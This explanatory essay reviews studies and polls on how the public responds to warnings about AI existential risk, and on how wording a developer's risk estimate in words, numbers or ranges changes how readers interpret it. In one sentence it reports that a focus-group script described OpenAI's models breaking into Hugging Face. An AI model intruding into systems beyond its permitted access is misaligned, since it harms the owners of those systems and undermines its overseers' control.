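In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Huber, writing for the University of Zurich, reports that people remained aware of present dangers even after reading apocalyptic warnings. This counts against critics' argument that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present problems such as biased AI systems. It also counts against one version of the complaint that AI companies warn of catastrophe to distract the public, though it is little evidence about the companies' motives.

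Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to persuade people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

The source of a warning seems to matter. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious showed focus groups a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. This fits the idea that people find a danger more likely once they can picture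 it, but the firm had also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico survey of over 2,000 adults in September. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. The poll doesn't show why people were worried, and because "moderate" is a vague probability word, it doesn't show what probability they had in mind either.

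*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports numerical estimates from 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded, so the answers were conditional forecasts. The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on the subject and are unlikely to represent anyone else.

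### One sentence written three ways

Suppose a developer privately estimates a 5% chance that, within a year, one of its models will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It could publish this estimate in any of three forms.

| Wording | What the experiments predict |
|---|---|
| "Within a year, one of our models could be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon." | An average reading of perhaps 45% to 50%, with some people near zero and others well above half |
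| "It is very unlikely that, within a year, one of our models will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon." | A typical reading of about 33%, with attention on the event not happening |
| "We put the chance at 3% to 8% that, within a year, one of our models will be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon." | Readings much closer to 5%, though many will still be too high |

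These predictions are rough because they come mostly from studies of everyday events and the climate, and readers with strong opinions about AI may answer quite differently. The third is the least certain, because Budescu and colleagues tested ranges only alongside words, not on their own. Even when their readers could see that "very unlikely" meant less than 10%, their median estimate for it was 17%, so the developer shouldn't expect everyone to settle on 5%. But readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges in their answers.

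On this evidence, the first sentence would lead the average reader to overestimate the developer's figure by a factor of about nine, and the second by nearly seven. The second might still reassure more people, because "very unlikely" emphasizes safety.

Budescu and colleagues would probably advise the developer to use a word and a range together, as in "very unlikely (3% to 8%)". They also recommended defining the event precisely, which matters just as much here because a reader could easily remember the 8% as the chance of an attack.

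The developer also has a selfish reason to include the range. If the event happens, the public may decide the company was wrong. *When unlikely outcomes occur* reports experiments on this situation. Forecasters lost the least credibility when their original forecast was numerical, and those who gave a range did as well as those who gave a single figure.
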